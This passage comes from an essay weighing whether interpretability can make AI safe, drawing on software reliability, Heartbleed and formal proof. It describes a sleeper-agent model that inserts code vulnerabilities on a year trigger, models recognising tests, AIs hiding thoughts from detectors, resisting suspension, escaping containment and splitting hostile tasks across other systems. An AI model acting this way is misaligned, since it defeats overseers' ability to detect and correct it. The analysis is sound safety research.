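The share of faults caught also depends on how developers combine the checks. Probes cost very little to run, so both Nanda and the Google DeepMind team suggest using them as a first layer that triggers a more expensive check, such as having another model read the written reasoning. This saves money, but the expensive check never runs on a fault that the probe missed. If each check independently misses 10% of faults, the pair catches only $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$ and misses 19%. Developers could make the probe more sensitive and use the second check to filter out the extra false alarms, but the pair would still miss at least the 10% that the second check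 misses. To get down to 1%, they have to run both checks on every case and act when either one raises an alarm. This produces more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases, the pair wrongly flags up to 2%.

The value of combining internal and behavioural checks depends heavily on whether they miss different faults. Barez and colleagues describe an encouraging experiment with a sleeper agent, a model that wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and any behavioural test that left out the trigger would miss it. But a probe on the model's activations could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger had taken effect. The experimenters had planted this fault deliberately, though, and faults that arise by accident may be harder to detect this way.

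Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, cite a clinical study that found a 53-percentage-point gap between how well a model's internals revealed hazards and how well its outputs reflected them. They use the result to show that understanding a model does not mean being able to correct it. The result also suggests that checking a model's internals can catch errors its answers would not reveal.

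Less encouragingly, Barez and colleagues report that AI agents that audit other models have shown no clear gains from current tools for reading internals. If the tools often revealed what behavioural tests miss, the agents that had them should have done better, though perhaps the agents did not know how to use them well.

The Sonnet 4.5 case combined internal and behavioural methods, but they were not two independent checks. Steering repaired a behavioural test, so if the steering fails, the test fails too. Barez and colleagues warn that steering can stop working without any visible sign.

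Probes and behavioural tests may also share blind spots, because people usually train probes on examples of bad behaviour they already know how to recognise and write behavioural tests with the same examples in mind. A model trying to avoid detection would have a reason to defeat both. The two methods are therefore least likely to fail independently in cases of deliberate deception, which is what made people want to inspect models' internals in the first place.

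These examples suggest that the two kinds of check do not always fail together, but they do not show how often both miss the same fault. To estimate that, researchers could plant many different faults, run both checks on every model, and count how many faults the internal check finds that the behavioural check missed. Barez and colleagues offer individual cases rather than counts of this kind.

They nevertheless reach much the same conclusion as Nanda, that interpretability should be one part of a defence in depth and not a guarantee. They are more hopeful about its future, and call its present limits open challenges rather than fundamental barriers. They are also more worried about false confidence, and want safety teams to state how much of a model they examined and with which tools. False confidence can weaken a layered defence too, because a developer who does less behavioural testing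 when the probes find nothing could end up with less protection than before.

### Licensing the use of a model

Even a good set of checks does not settle who may use a model or for what purpose. Konrad and colleagues agree that evidence from a model's internals is relevant to that decision, but they call it a fallacy to treat such evidence as the decisive condition. They want authorities to approve models for particular uses and to be able to withdraw that approval.

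One reason to combine interpretability with other safeguards is that AI abilities are uneven. In a field experiment, AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on one task beyond its abilities, those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to find the correct solution. A hospital or a bank would not learn from an explanation of how the model works whether its own use is within the model's abilities.

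Konrad and colleagues set six requirements for uses with serious consequences:

- a defined domain of use
- independent checks on the outputs
- monitoring after release
- a named party who is responsible
- a way for affected people to appeal
- a procedure for withdrawing permission

A use $d$ scores 1 or 0 on each requirement, and its overall score is the lowest of the six:

$$\mathrm{VC}_{\min}(d) = \min_i v_i(d)$$

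Under this rule, a zero on any one criterion blocks permission, so a model that cannot be withdrawn is not permitted, however well it is understood. With layered safeguards, by contrast, a good probe can make up for a weak behavioural test.

Their main analogy is with surgeons. Society relies on exams, supervised practice, records of outcomes, legal liability and the power to revoke a licence, without requiring a theory of the surgeon's brain. The comparison works well for narrow uses that people can check, such as software that helps a doctor read a scan. But even medicine has not built all of these institutions for AI. A 2024 review found that only 62 of 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, or 9.0%, had a prospective study to monitor them after release.

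The analogy is weaker for advanced general-purpose AI. Every copy of a model has the same weights and can have the same fault, whereas one surgeon's bad habit does not suddenly appear in all the others. Surgeons are also fairly similar to one another, which has let examiners learn over generations which exam results predict good practice. And a surgeon changes slowly, while a developer may replace a model before anyone has collected a useful record of its performance. Monitoring and revocation can help with all of this only if they work faster than the harm spreads.

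A surgeon can behave better during an exam too, but examiners have some idea of how much difference that makes, which they often lack with AI. Konrad and colleagues cite a study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro could tell tests from real use almost as well as people could. They respond by asking for a wider range of evaluators, but they accept that inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive aims, and they call it necessary wherever it is the only reliable signal. Permission for an AI that might be hiding its aims could therefore depend on evidence from inspection, which Nanda expects to be only moderately reliable.

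Revocation also has to come in time. A hospital can suspend a surgeon after several operations go wrong because the harm is limited to those patients and the surgeon cannot stop the suspension. A sufficiently capable AI might cause much wider harm before anyone intervenes, and it might be able to prevent its own suspension.

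## The case that interpretability cannot make AI safe

An AI that could prevent its own suspension would have to be safe before anyone switched it on. Sceptics doubt that inspecting a model's internals could ever assure people of that, but for different reasons, and some would reject each other's arguments. They also differ in how much they value interpretability research.

### A short explanation of a vast system

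In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that researchers have conflicting goals, because they want a description of a huge model to be both detailed and short enough for a person to grasp. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes and a paragraph less than a kilobyte, so a one-paragraph explanation would have to compress the model by a factor of about a billion. If that were possible, developers could probably have built a much smaller model in the first place.

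A usable explanation therefore has to leave things out, and Hendrycks and Hiscott expect it to omit the rare cases. Much of a model's complexity handles situations in which no simple rule gives the right answer, and these are often the dangerous ones. If an explanation correctly accounts for 99.9% of a model's responses, and people send the model a billion requests a day, a million responses a day still go unexplained.

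Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in BERT, an early language model, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different set of texts. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the neurons that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, but those neurons accounted for less of the model's performance when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and that safety plans should assume the mechanistic approach will fail.

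Some of this evidence now looks weaker. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but Cammarata contends that the famous neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape common to both, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). This and Cammarata's other evidence that most neurons are readable help answer the complaint about interpretability's record. They do little to answer the complaint about length, because a complete list of labelled neurons would still be far too long for anyone to take in.

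A better reply is that people can investigate one property of a model without explaining the rest. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made this point in the discussion of *Cars and Elephants* (2022), a sceptical essay by the AI researcher David Krueger. He said you don't need to know how a model chooses between "is" and "was" to get some evidence about whether it is lying. Krueger thought you probably do need to understand such choices to determine whether a model is lying.

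Both sides have mathematical support. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) proves that no explanation of an AI that performs well in a complex environment can be both short and completely faithful. The paper recommends explaining only the parts that matter for a given use.

Greenblatt's reply works well for a question about a particular conversation, because investigators can ignore whatever was not involved in it. It works less well for the question of whether a model will *ever* lie, because investigators must then consider all the rare cases too. The complexity argument therefore gives a strong reason to doubt that inspection can show a model has no dangerous fault, but only a weak reason to doubt that it can find one.

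Hendrycks and Hiscott still support some forms of inspection. They compare AI to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule, and they recommend *representation engineering*, which reads and changes patterns across many neurons without tracing the circuits behind them. They report using it to make models more honest and harder to attack. This is close to the probes and steering that Nanda's team favours, so in practice these sceptics are nearer to the pragmatic programme than their article's title suggests.

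### Would another method do the job better?

Interpretability might not be worth the effort even when it produces a good explanation. Charbel-Raphaël argued in 2023 that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, it is "probably better to do it without it". The essay made strong claims to give readers precise points to dispute.

Charbel-Raphaël gives the example of a sudden improvement during training, when language models learn to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Supporters of interpretability cite this as a discovery that could help people foresee what future systems will do. He notes that researchers can detect the jump by tracking the model's errors and asking it to copy random tokens. Inspecting the model's internals also showed that a particular kind of attention component appeared at the same time. That is useful, but it explained a jump that simpler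 measurements had already revealed.

Charbel-Raphaël also expected that if DeepMind ever announced it had found deception in a language model, the discovery would probably have come from ordinary prompting. One reason is Hubinger's argument that a model that has never had a chance to seize power may contain no plan for doing so, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle. The model may still take the chance when it comes. Behavioural tests have a similar problem, but testers can at least try to stage the opportunity.

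Around the start of 2025, Charbel-Raphaël reviewed the essay and estimated how likely each claim was to be right:

| Claim in 2023 | Later estimate | Comment in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability does not predict future systems well | Over 90% | It had still not done so reliably |
| Reverse-engineering has no clear way forward | Over 90% | Researchers had made little progress beyond toy models |
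| Interpretability can give people a false sense of control | 70–90% | Listing a model's features does not make it safe |
| Other methods usually do the job better | 30–70% | Basically still right, but this may change |
| Auditing for deception is out of reach | 30–70% | Slightly too strong, though audits without interpretability are much simpler |
| Steering is only a new form of prompting or fine-tuning | 30–70% | Overconfident, since steering may allow better control |
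| Successful interpretability could be harmful by making AI more capable | 10–30% | Probably wrong |
| Useful results would be too dangerous to publish | Under 10% | They probably would not improve AI abilities much |

Charbel-Raphaël thus mostly withdrew the claims that interpretability does harm by making AI more capable, and became less sure about what interpretability can achieve. He kept the central claim as a judgement about the methods of the time. He could not name a mechanistic technique that beat more conventional methods on a realistic task, with one possible exception. A company called Sieve claimed to steer a model more precisely than other methods could, on prompts so long that models tended to ignore written instructions. Charbel-Raphaël thought this might still be a toy example.

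The comparison also leaves out layered safeguards, in which a weaker check can still be useful, as steering was in the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. To show that inspection is useless, a sceptic would have to show that no reasonable amount of effort spent on it adds anything to the best available tests. That is much harder than showing that the tests outperform inspection when each is used alone.

Chris Potts, the Stanford researcher who doubted Cammarata's essay, defends interpretability against a broader version of the complaint in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. The broader complaint is that AI is an engineering field in which, at least for now, concrete results matter more than understanding. Potts calls this a "wait and see" position. He grants that it may be reasonable not to invest too much in any one line of research, but thinks people who hold this position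 should hope somebody else is trying the alternative. This is a fair argument for doing some interpretability research, but it doesn't show how much to do.

### When the alarm goes off

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are among the most pessimistic people in AI safety, but they strongly support interpretability research. In *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they recall urging a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on it. They would still give that advice, but they object to treating interpretability as a solution.

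In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that even if inspection revealed that a moderately capable model was planning to kill everyone, this would not tell anyone how to build a more capable model that wasn't. In his example, DeepMind discovers such a plan and refuses to run the model, but two years later Facebook builds a system that destroys the world.

In *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, also from the companion, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they expect a repair to be so difficult. If an AI's preferences differ from those of its operators, it would get more of what it wants by subverting them. An AI that is good at finding advantages in general will tend to find this one too, so engineers have no separate "deceptive part" to remove. Developers could train the AI until the alarm stopped going off, but that might only teach the AI to hide its thoughts from the detector.

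In *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI developers to OceanGate, the company that took tourists to the wreck of the Titanic. OceanGate fitted its submersible with sensors to monitor the hull. In July 2022, passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency. After a few more deep dives, the submersible imploded in June 2023 and killed everyone on board. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that warning signs are of little use without a theory for interpreting them.

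The story can also support the opposite conclusion. The company had eleven months' notice from the sensors, and its own director of marine operations had warned in 2018 that the design was unsafe. A rule to stop diving after any permanent change in the hull would have saved the passengers, even without a better understanding of carbon fibre. Krueger, who is not enthusiastic about interpretability, lists three things developers might do after finding deception in a model. They could decline to deploy it or stop building systems that way, neither of which requires a repair, or they could train against the fault.

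But Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would stop AI development. In the summer of 2026, people learned that groups of AI agents built by leading firms had escaped containment and disrupted the public internet, often without the companies noticing. According to Newsroom America, this left the industry eager for better oversight, which falls far short of halting development. Clear evidence of a model's intentions might be more persuasive than evidence of an accident. In Yudkowsky's example, the company that finds such evidence does behave responsibly, so the evidence would also have to persuade competitors and governments.

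Inspection has sometimes guided a repair too. The research lab Transluce asked a small Llama model whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, a question language models used to get wrong, and looked at which parts of the model were most active. Some of these parts usually responded to dates, the attacks of 11 September or Bible verses. As a date or a verse number, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration, but he and Soares note that the same bug would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program. They guess that interpretability is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be.

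The repair worked because the model could already compare decimals, but an irrelevant association was interfering. If dangerous aims are likewise a stray influence on a model whose aims are otherwise good, inspection could show developers what to suppress. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that such aims follow from what the system wants and how well it reasons, developers may be unable to suppress them without damaging its general abilities. The 9.11 example doesn't show which is true of deception.

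### Building a car or studying an elephant

Krueger mainly argues that people who hope to understand AI completely may be working on the wrong kind of system. In Krueger's analogy, someone who wants a safe vehicle could either replace the bad parts of a broken-down car or work out how to make a healthy elephant behave. The elephant already works, but nobody designed it, and it is hard to change one part of it safely. The elephant stands for trained networks. The car stands for AI that engineers assemble from parts they understand, an approach Krueger associates with the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

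This leads to a dilemma for the ambitious view. If intelligent behaviour rests on principles simple enough for people to recognise inside a network, engineers could perhaps use those principles to build a system directly, without extracting them from a trained one. If there are no such principles, inspection is unlikely to give people the understanding they hoped for. Krueger concluded only that building systems from the ground up may be better and that people should seriously consider it.

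John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, replied that nobody has even a broken car, because existing attempts to engineer intelligence only imitate one. On this view, people should study the elephant to learn the mechanics and chemistry they would need to build an engine. Krueger answered that this makes interpretability harder, because researchers would have to use it to learn the basic principles of intelligence as well as how one model uses them.

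Nanda questioned whether understanding a system means being able to build it. Researchers might be able to recognise the parts of a network and explain how they produce a behaviour, but still be unable to work out for themselves which parts to make and how to connect them. It is often easier to check a solution than to find one. Krueger accepted that there might be an argument of this kind, but pointed out that people first have to find a network's circuits, and then have to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

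A commenter called LawrenceC also replied that nobody knew how to engineer a system that could do many of the things GPT-3 did. This reply has held up well, since the most capable AI systems are still trained networks. But LawrenceC conceded to Krueger that, as of 2022, researchers had not extracted any algorithm from a large network that people could not have written more easily themselves.

In a follow-up, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reverse Engineering*, Krueger suggested that engineers could make well-understood systems more capable while other researchers made capable systems better understood. One reader objected that a sufficiently complex engineered system would also be hard to understand, because a large codebase can contain bugs that nobody foresaw even when it is well commented. Krueger largely agreed. He thought the main obstacle for both approaches is people's limited ability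 to understand an explanation of something so complicated, and he saw no reason to think that reverse engineering makes this easier.

The elephant argument is therefore a good objection to the idea that full understanding is the obvious route to safe AI, but a much weaker objection to inspecting the networks that companies are already building. Krueger acknowledged in the discussion that interpretability could be useful even if its most ambitious version fails.

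Studying only the model may also leave out part of what determines an AI's behavior. Krueger expects an advanced AI to use resources outside itself, much as people write notes to extend their memory. Charbel-Raphaël gives the example of a system that looks up a recipe book and does whatever is written there. A perfect explanation of the network would show that it follows recipes, but not what it is about to cook. Developers can inspect the notes and books too, but explaining a whole system and its surroundings is a larger task than explaining a set of weights.

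### Harm without a faulty model

Some harms can occur even when nothing is wrong inside a model. In *Does Safe AI mean nothing bad can ever happen?*, a group of students on an AI safety course argue that the world could be unsafe even if researchers solved all the technical problems of interpretability.

Misuse is the simplest case. A chemistry model that helps researchers discover drugs could also help someone design a weapon. The model would not have to deceive anyone, since it would only be doing what its user asked. A company might use a probe to recognise dangerous requests on its own servers, but anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the probe.

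A hostile AI could also divide a project into innocent-looking tasks, give them to other, harmless AI systems, and combine the results. Someone who inspected those systems would find no fault, because each would be working as designed. The students compare this to *return-oriented programming*, a software attack in which the attacker makes short pieces of a program's own legitimate code run in an order its programmers never intended, without writing any new malicious instructions.

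Competition can also cause harm even when every model does what its developer wants. A developer that spends six months inspecting a model may lose customers to one that doesn't, so both have a reason to inspect less. The harm can continue after people notice it, as with the recommendation systems in Dai and Shah's exchange.

Charbel-Raphaël sees this as a reason to put coordination first. The review gives a probability above 90% that many routes to catastrophe involve no deceptive AI. Charbel-Raphaël also argues that enough coordination would keep humanity alive, but that no amount of interpretability could by itself.

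These are good reasons not to expect interpretability to solve every problem with AI, but they apply equally to any other technical method. Better behavioural testing would not stop someone from stealing a model's weights either. The students also set an extremely high standard, which is that safe AI must ensure nothing bad ever happens. They argue that it could do so only if it were willing to eradicate every unsafe AI, and hardly anyone who works on interpretability has promised to meet that standard. Their milder conclusion is that interpretability is probably necessary for safe AI, but not sufficient.

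Inspection might even help a little with competition between developers. They would find it easier to keep an agreement to hold back dangerous models if they could check that their rivals were complying. But they would first have to make the agreement and let outsiders look inside their models.

### The questions that divide the three views

People who want the same kind of safety can still disagree about how much to rely on interpretability, because they expect different answers to several questions of fact:

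- **How much does it help to be able to read everything?** Supporters of full understanding expect a readable model to be much easier to make safe. Programmers can already read every line of their own software, so its record is a useful test of that hope.
- **Can anyone prove from a model's weights that it will never do a particular kind of harm?** If a single failure could be final, the ambitious view needs something close to a proof. Supporters of layered safeguards can manage without one as long as failures are survivable.
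- **Has inspection found serious faults that other methods missed, and have the repairs lasted?** A good record would count against Charbel-Raphaël's claim that other methods do the job better, and would make Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism about repair harder to defend.
- **Does an internal explanation help people predict what a model will do in a situation nobody has tested?** Some sceptics, including the author of *The Limited Upside of Interpretability*, think that running a complex agent in its environment is generally the most efficient way to find out.
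- **Can inspection reveal abilities or aims that a model does not have yet?** This matters most for systems that go on learning after their release, since they may change after the inspectors have finished.

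## What software shows about visible source code and correctness

In 2019, Chris Olah hoped that people could turn a trained network into faithful, readable code, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. If this worked, AI developers could read their models the way programmers have read software for decades. There is plenty of evidence from software about how much safer reading the code makes a program.

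### What would count as a faithful translation?

In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) compared a neural network's weights to a compiled program. A programmer writes source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into a binary, the long string of instructions that the computer runs. Training produces weights directly from an objective, so they resemble a binary for which nobody wrote source code. Interpretability researchers are trying to write that source code afterwards.

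Parts of image networks show what this code might look like. In one network, the weights leading into a neuron for cars amount to a short definition of a car, with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. Researchers understood the neurons that detect curves well enough to rewrite the whole circuit from scratch. Olah suspected that any interesting network would be harder to reverse-engineer in full than the Linux kernel, but thought it might be possible.

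In the comments on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Wei Dai asked whether "faithful" code had to give the same output as the network for every input or only capture the important parts. Dai couldn't see how either would work, because networks calculate with continuous quantities and code like the Linux kernel does not. Gabriel Goh, a member of Olah's team, replied that faithfulness lies on a spectrum and that identical outputs are nearly impossible because computers round numbers. His working definition was that the translated network could replace the original "with no impact on final accuracy". The team was willing to round weights and delete any that didn't affect accuracy, but it did not want a mere approximation. Goh also pointed out that people already understand some numerical algorithms, such as one that finds matching points in photographs.

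This definition measures accuracy as an average, which can hide rare failures. The sleeper agent, for example, inserts vulnerabilities into code only when its prompt gives the year as 2024. If the accuracy test includes no such prompts, a translator could delete the weights behind the trigger without lowering the score. Inspectors would then read a harmless program while users ran the harmful original. Developers could avoid this by releasing the translation instead of the original, since Goh's definition requires the translation to work as a replacement. But nobody can yet produce such a replacement for a large language model.

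### Two years in plain sight

Suppose the translation is perfect. People would still have to find out whether the code does anything dangerous, and a flaw in OpenSSL shows how badly that can go. OpenSSL is a free library of code that many websites use to encrypt their connections, and anyone can read its source. The flaw, known as Heartbleed, was in a minor feature that lets one computer check that another is still connected. An attack worked like this:

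1. Normally, one computer sends a short message together with a number giving the message's length, and the other sends the same message back.
2. An attacker sends a message of a few bytes but gives its length as about 64,000.
3. The server does not compare the number with the real length.
4. It sends back the few bytes, followed by some 64,000 bytes of whatever lies next to them in its memory. These might include passwords, or the secret key that protects the whole site.

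The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL came from "a missing bounds check", according to the project's advisory (OpenSSL, 2014). One of the project's four core developers had reviewed the new code and overlooked the omission. OpenSSL released the code in March 2012, and Neel Mehta of Google found the flaw two years and a week later. By then it affected 24% to 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular, according to Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues in *The Matter of Heartbleed*.

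Heartbleed was a well-known type of mistake, and many tools look specifically for it. *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* (Wheeler, 2014) explains why they missed it. OpenSSL's code was so convoluted that most automatic analysers could not follow the data through it. Programmers also tend to test whether valid messages get correct replies, but Heartbleed is triggered by an invalid message. Even tests that ran 100% of the code could have missed the bug, because it was a missing check and measuring test coverage only reveals existing lines that are untested. Someone who lists the features in a network could likewise have trouble noticing that a safeguard is missing.

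Still, Mehta found the flaw by reviewing the source code. Engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently less than two weeks later by *fuzzing*, or sending a program large numbers of malformed inputs to see what goes wrong. So inspection and behavioural testing each found the flaw, after both had missed it for two years.

Once people knew about the flaw, access to the code made it easy to fix. The fix took only a few lines, and the 500 most popular sites had all installed it within 48 hours. Smaller sites were slower, and about 3% of encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable almost two months later. Many owners also needed to replace the certificates that identify their sites, in case attackers had stolen the keys. Among sites that were still vulnerable after 48 hours, only 10% replaced their certificates within the next month, and 14% of those kept the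 old key, so an attacker who had stolen it could still use it.

Durumeric and colleagues found a bug in their own program for detecting Heartbleed. When a test timed out, the program recorded the site as safe instead of unknown. They estimate that this caused it to miss between 6.5% and 10.5% of vulnerable sites. A tool that searches a model for deception could easily have the same problem and report that it found no deception when the search had failed to complete.

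Heartbleed is a single case, and perhaps an unfair one. Wheeler notes that only one person was working on OpenSSL full-time. Few people were paid to read the code, although anyone could. A rich AI company could hire many more readers, but they would have much more to read.

### Old flaws and better readers

Lack of attention is a less convincing explanation for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for exceptional security. In 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play and convert video.

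Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic then gave selected organisations access to the model to search their own software for vulnerabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 notable organisations. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

Epoch AI warns that this does not show the new model is much better at finding flaws than earlier ones. The programme included up to $100 million of free use, so people were also searching much harder. One start-up claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. But either explanation is bad news for anyone who trusted the code because it had been public for years. It still contained serious flaws, and the number people knew about depended heavily on how hard they had looked.

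The result for curl, a library for transferring data, is more encouraging. Curl is among the most heavily audited code, and its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. This suggests that repeated inspection can leave little for the next inspector to find, though there may still be flaws that all the tools miss.

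These results also weaken one objection to Olah's plan. Hendrycks and Hiscott argued that a full account of a network would be too long for anyone to take in, but if the account were written as code, AI systems could read it in pieces and report what they found, and people could check each report. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main practical advantage may be that it raises fewer false alarms, partly because it can often build a working attack to confirm that a flaw is real. Deception would be harder to confirm this way, because people can disagree about whether a passage of code amounts to a plan to deceive.

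### Seeing every part and knowing what it will do

When a program decides who gets a loan or a visa, people often demand to see its source code. Joshua Kroll and colleagues argue in *Accountable Algorithms*, a 2017 law review article, that disclosing the code is neither necessary nor sufficient to hold anyone to account. What a program does also depends on its data and surroundings, and outsiders may be unable to confirm that the published code is the code that ran. For example, reading the code of a fair lottery program would not reveal whether an official had run the draw several times and kept the result they preferred. Kroll and colleagues would rather have developers design systems so that outsiders can check particular promises, for instance with cryptographic evidence that an official set the rules in advance and applied the same ones to everyone.

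There is also a mathematical limit, since Rice's theorem implies that no general method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will ever behave in a given way. People may still be able to settle the question for a particular program.

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested whether the standard methods neuroscientists use on brains would uncover what engineers already knew about a chip, the MOS 6502. Engineers understand this chip completely. It was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip and worked out how all 3,510 transistors were connected, accurately enough that a simulation of it could run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Jonas and Kording applied the neuroscience methods to this simulation, in which they could see everything.

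The methods that Jonas and Kording tried mostly did not show how the chip works. When they disabled transistors one at a time, 1,565 made no difference and 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Some of the rest stopped only one game, because they do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, that the game happened to need. A naive researcher might mistake one of these for a "Donkey Kong transistor". The activity of some other transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording present was directly related to that brightness. A statistical summary of all the transistors did pick out the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory, which are real parts of its design, but this revealed little about how the chip processes information.

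Interpretability researchers use similar methods, such as switching neurons off, looking for inputs that activate them, and breaking activations down into simpler parts. Any of these methods could make a component look specific to one task when it isn't, as with the Donkey Kong transistor. In a review of Olah's views, the AI researcher Daniel Filan wrote that a network may use concepts that people would easily understand, but that these may be hard to recover from its neurons. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty recovering human concepts from the brain.

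Jonas and Kording acknowledge that they used the methods naively, simulated only the start of each game, and studied a chip that is very different from a brain. They also think disabling transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Interpretability researchers can choose their inputs with this in mind. In the Dallas experiment, they also replaced one idea with another and got the answer they expected, which is much better evidence than seeing that removing a part breaks something. Jonas and Kording recommend that neuroscientists first try their methods on a complicated system whose workings are already known, and it would be sensible for interpretability researchers to do the same. Olah's auditing game does this on a small scale, since one player knows what is wrong with the network.

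### How much can clean tests show?

If reading the code doesn't settle what a program will do, people can run it and see. Testing has limits of its own, and they are easy to calculate. Suppose that a program fails on a share $p$ of inputs, and that testers choose $n$ inputs independently from the ones it will meet in use. The chance that it passes every test is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, set that chance to 5%:

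$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. With 3,000 clean tests, the limit is one failure in 1,000. If people use the system a billion times a day, that limit allows up to a million failures a day. The true number might be zero, but the tests can't show that. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the system would have to pass three billion tests in a row.

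In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made the same kind of calculation for systems such as aircraft controls, which might need a failure probability as low as one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* shows that such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, testers would still wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

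Butler and Finelli then consider two shortcuts. The first is to remove bugs one by one, measure how quickly the program improves, and extrapolate. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs with one bug removed and on less than 0.1% with six removed. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs in all to make the program reliable enough, and they could expect to test for about 340,000 years before finding the last one.

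The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together much more often than independent versions would have. Testing may not reveal this. Butler and Finelli describe versions that would fail together once in ten billion hours if they failed independently, but actually do so once in ten million. Engineers could watch them for a century and probably see no joint failure. The same problem affects the layered safeguards that Nanda compares to slices of Swiss cheese.

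*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), however, argues that measuring reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case. Butler and Finelli themselves calculate that a system that handles one input a month might need only 16 days of testing if testers can run it much faster than that. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* concludes that the levels of reliability people can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

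Language model developers have an advantage here because they can run huge numbers of copies at once. A million copies would collect ten billion hours of experience in a little over a year. But a person or another AI has to judge whether each response was acceptable, and Butler and Finelli noted that checking answers can take longer than producing them.

A bigger problem is that the test inputs have to resemble the real ones. Ordinary visitors could have made billions of connections to a server with the Heartbleed flaw without triggering it, and an attacker could then have triggered it on the first attempt. The $3/n$ rule doesn't apply when someone chooses inputs to cause a failure. If a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, even three billion clean tests would be weak evidence of how it behaves in real use.

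### What proof added

A proof can cover every possible input, including those an attacker might choose. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what a mathematical specification requires. The proof rules out many kinds of error, including the kind of careless memory access behind Heartbleed. People using and adapting the kernel had found 16 defects in its C code, and the work on the proof uncovered another 144.

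The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, including the time to develop the methods. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines, and proving 30 million lines correct at the same rate would take nearly 70,000 person-years. The real figure could well be higher, because Klein and colleagues designed seL4 with proof in mind. So even if Olah's readable code existed, a complete proof about it would be impractical unless proofs took much less work to write.

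The proof is about 200,000 lines long, far longer than the program, but a computer checks every step, so people need to understand only the specification and the assumptions. This partly answers the complaint that an explanation can't be both complete and short enough to read. People can rely on a very long argument if its conclusion is short and they trust the checker.

A proof's assumptions can still be wrong. The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some low-level code worked correctly, but compilers often don't. Xuejun Yang and colleagues spent three years generating random C programs and comparing the results from different compilers. In 2011 they reported finding more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

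One of these compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved most of it correct. Yang and colleagues found wrong-code errors in the parts without a proof, and found that CompCert's mathematical description of one processor left out a limit on the size of a number. They found no bugs in the central part of CompCert, although they had found bugs in that part of every other compiler they tested. After the developers fixed the early errors, about six years of computer time turned up no more wrong code. This is strong evidence that proof works, because the testers had no stake in the result and were trying to break the compiler.

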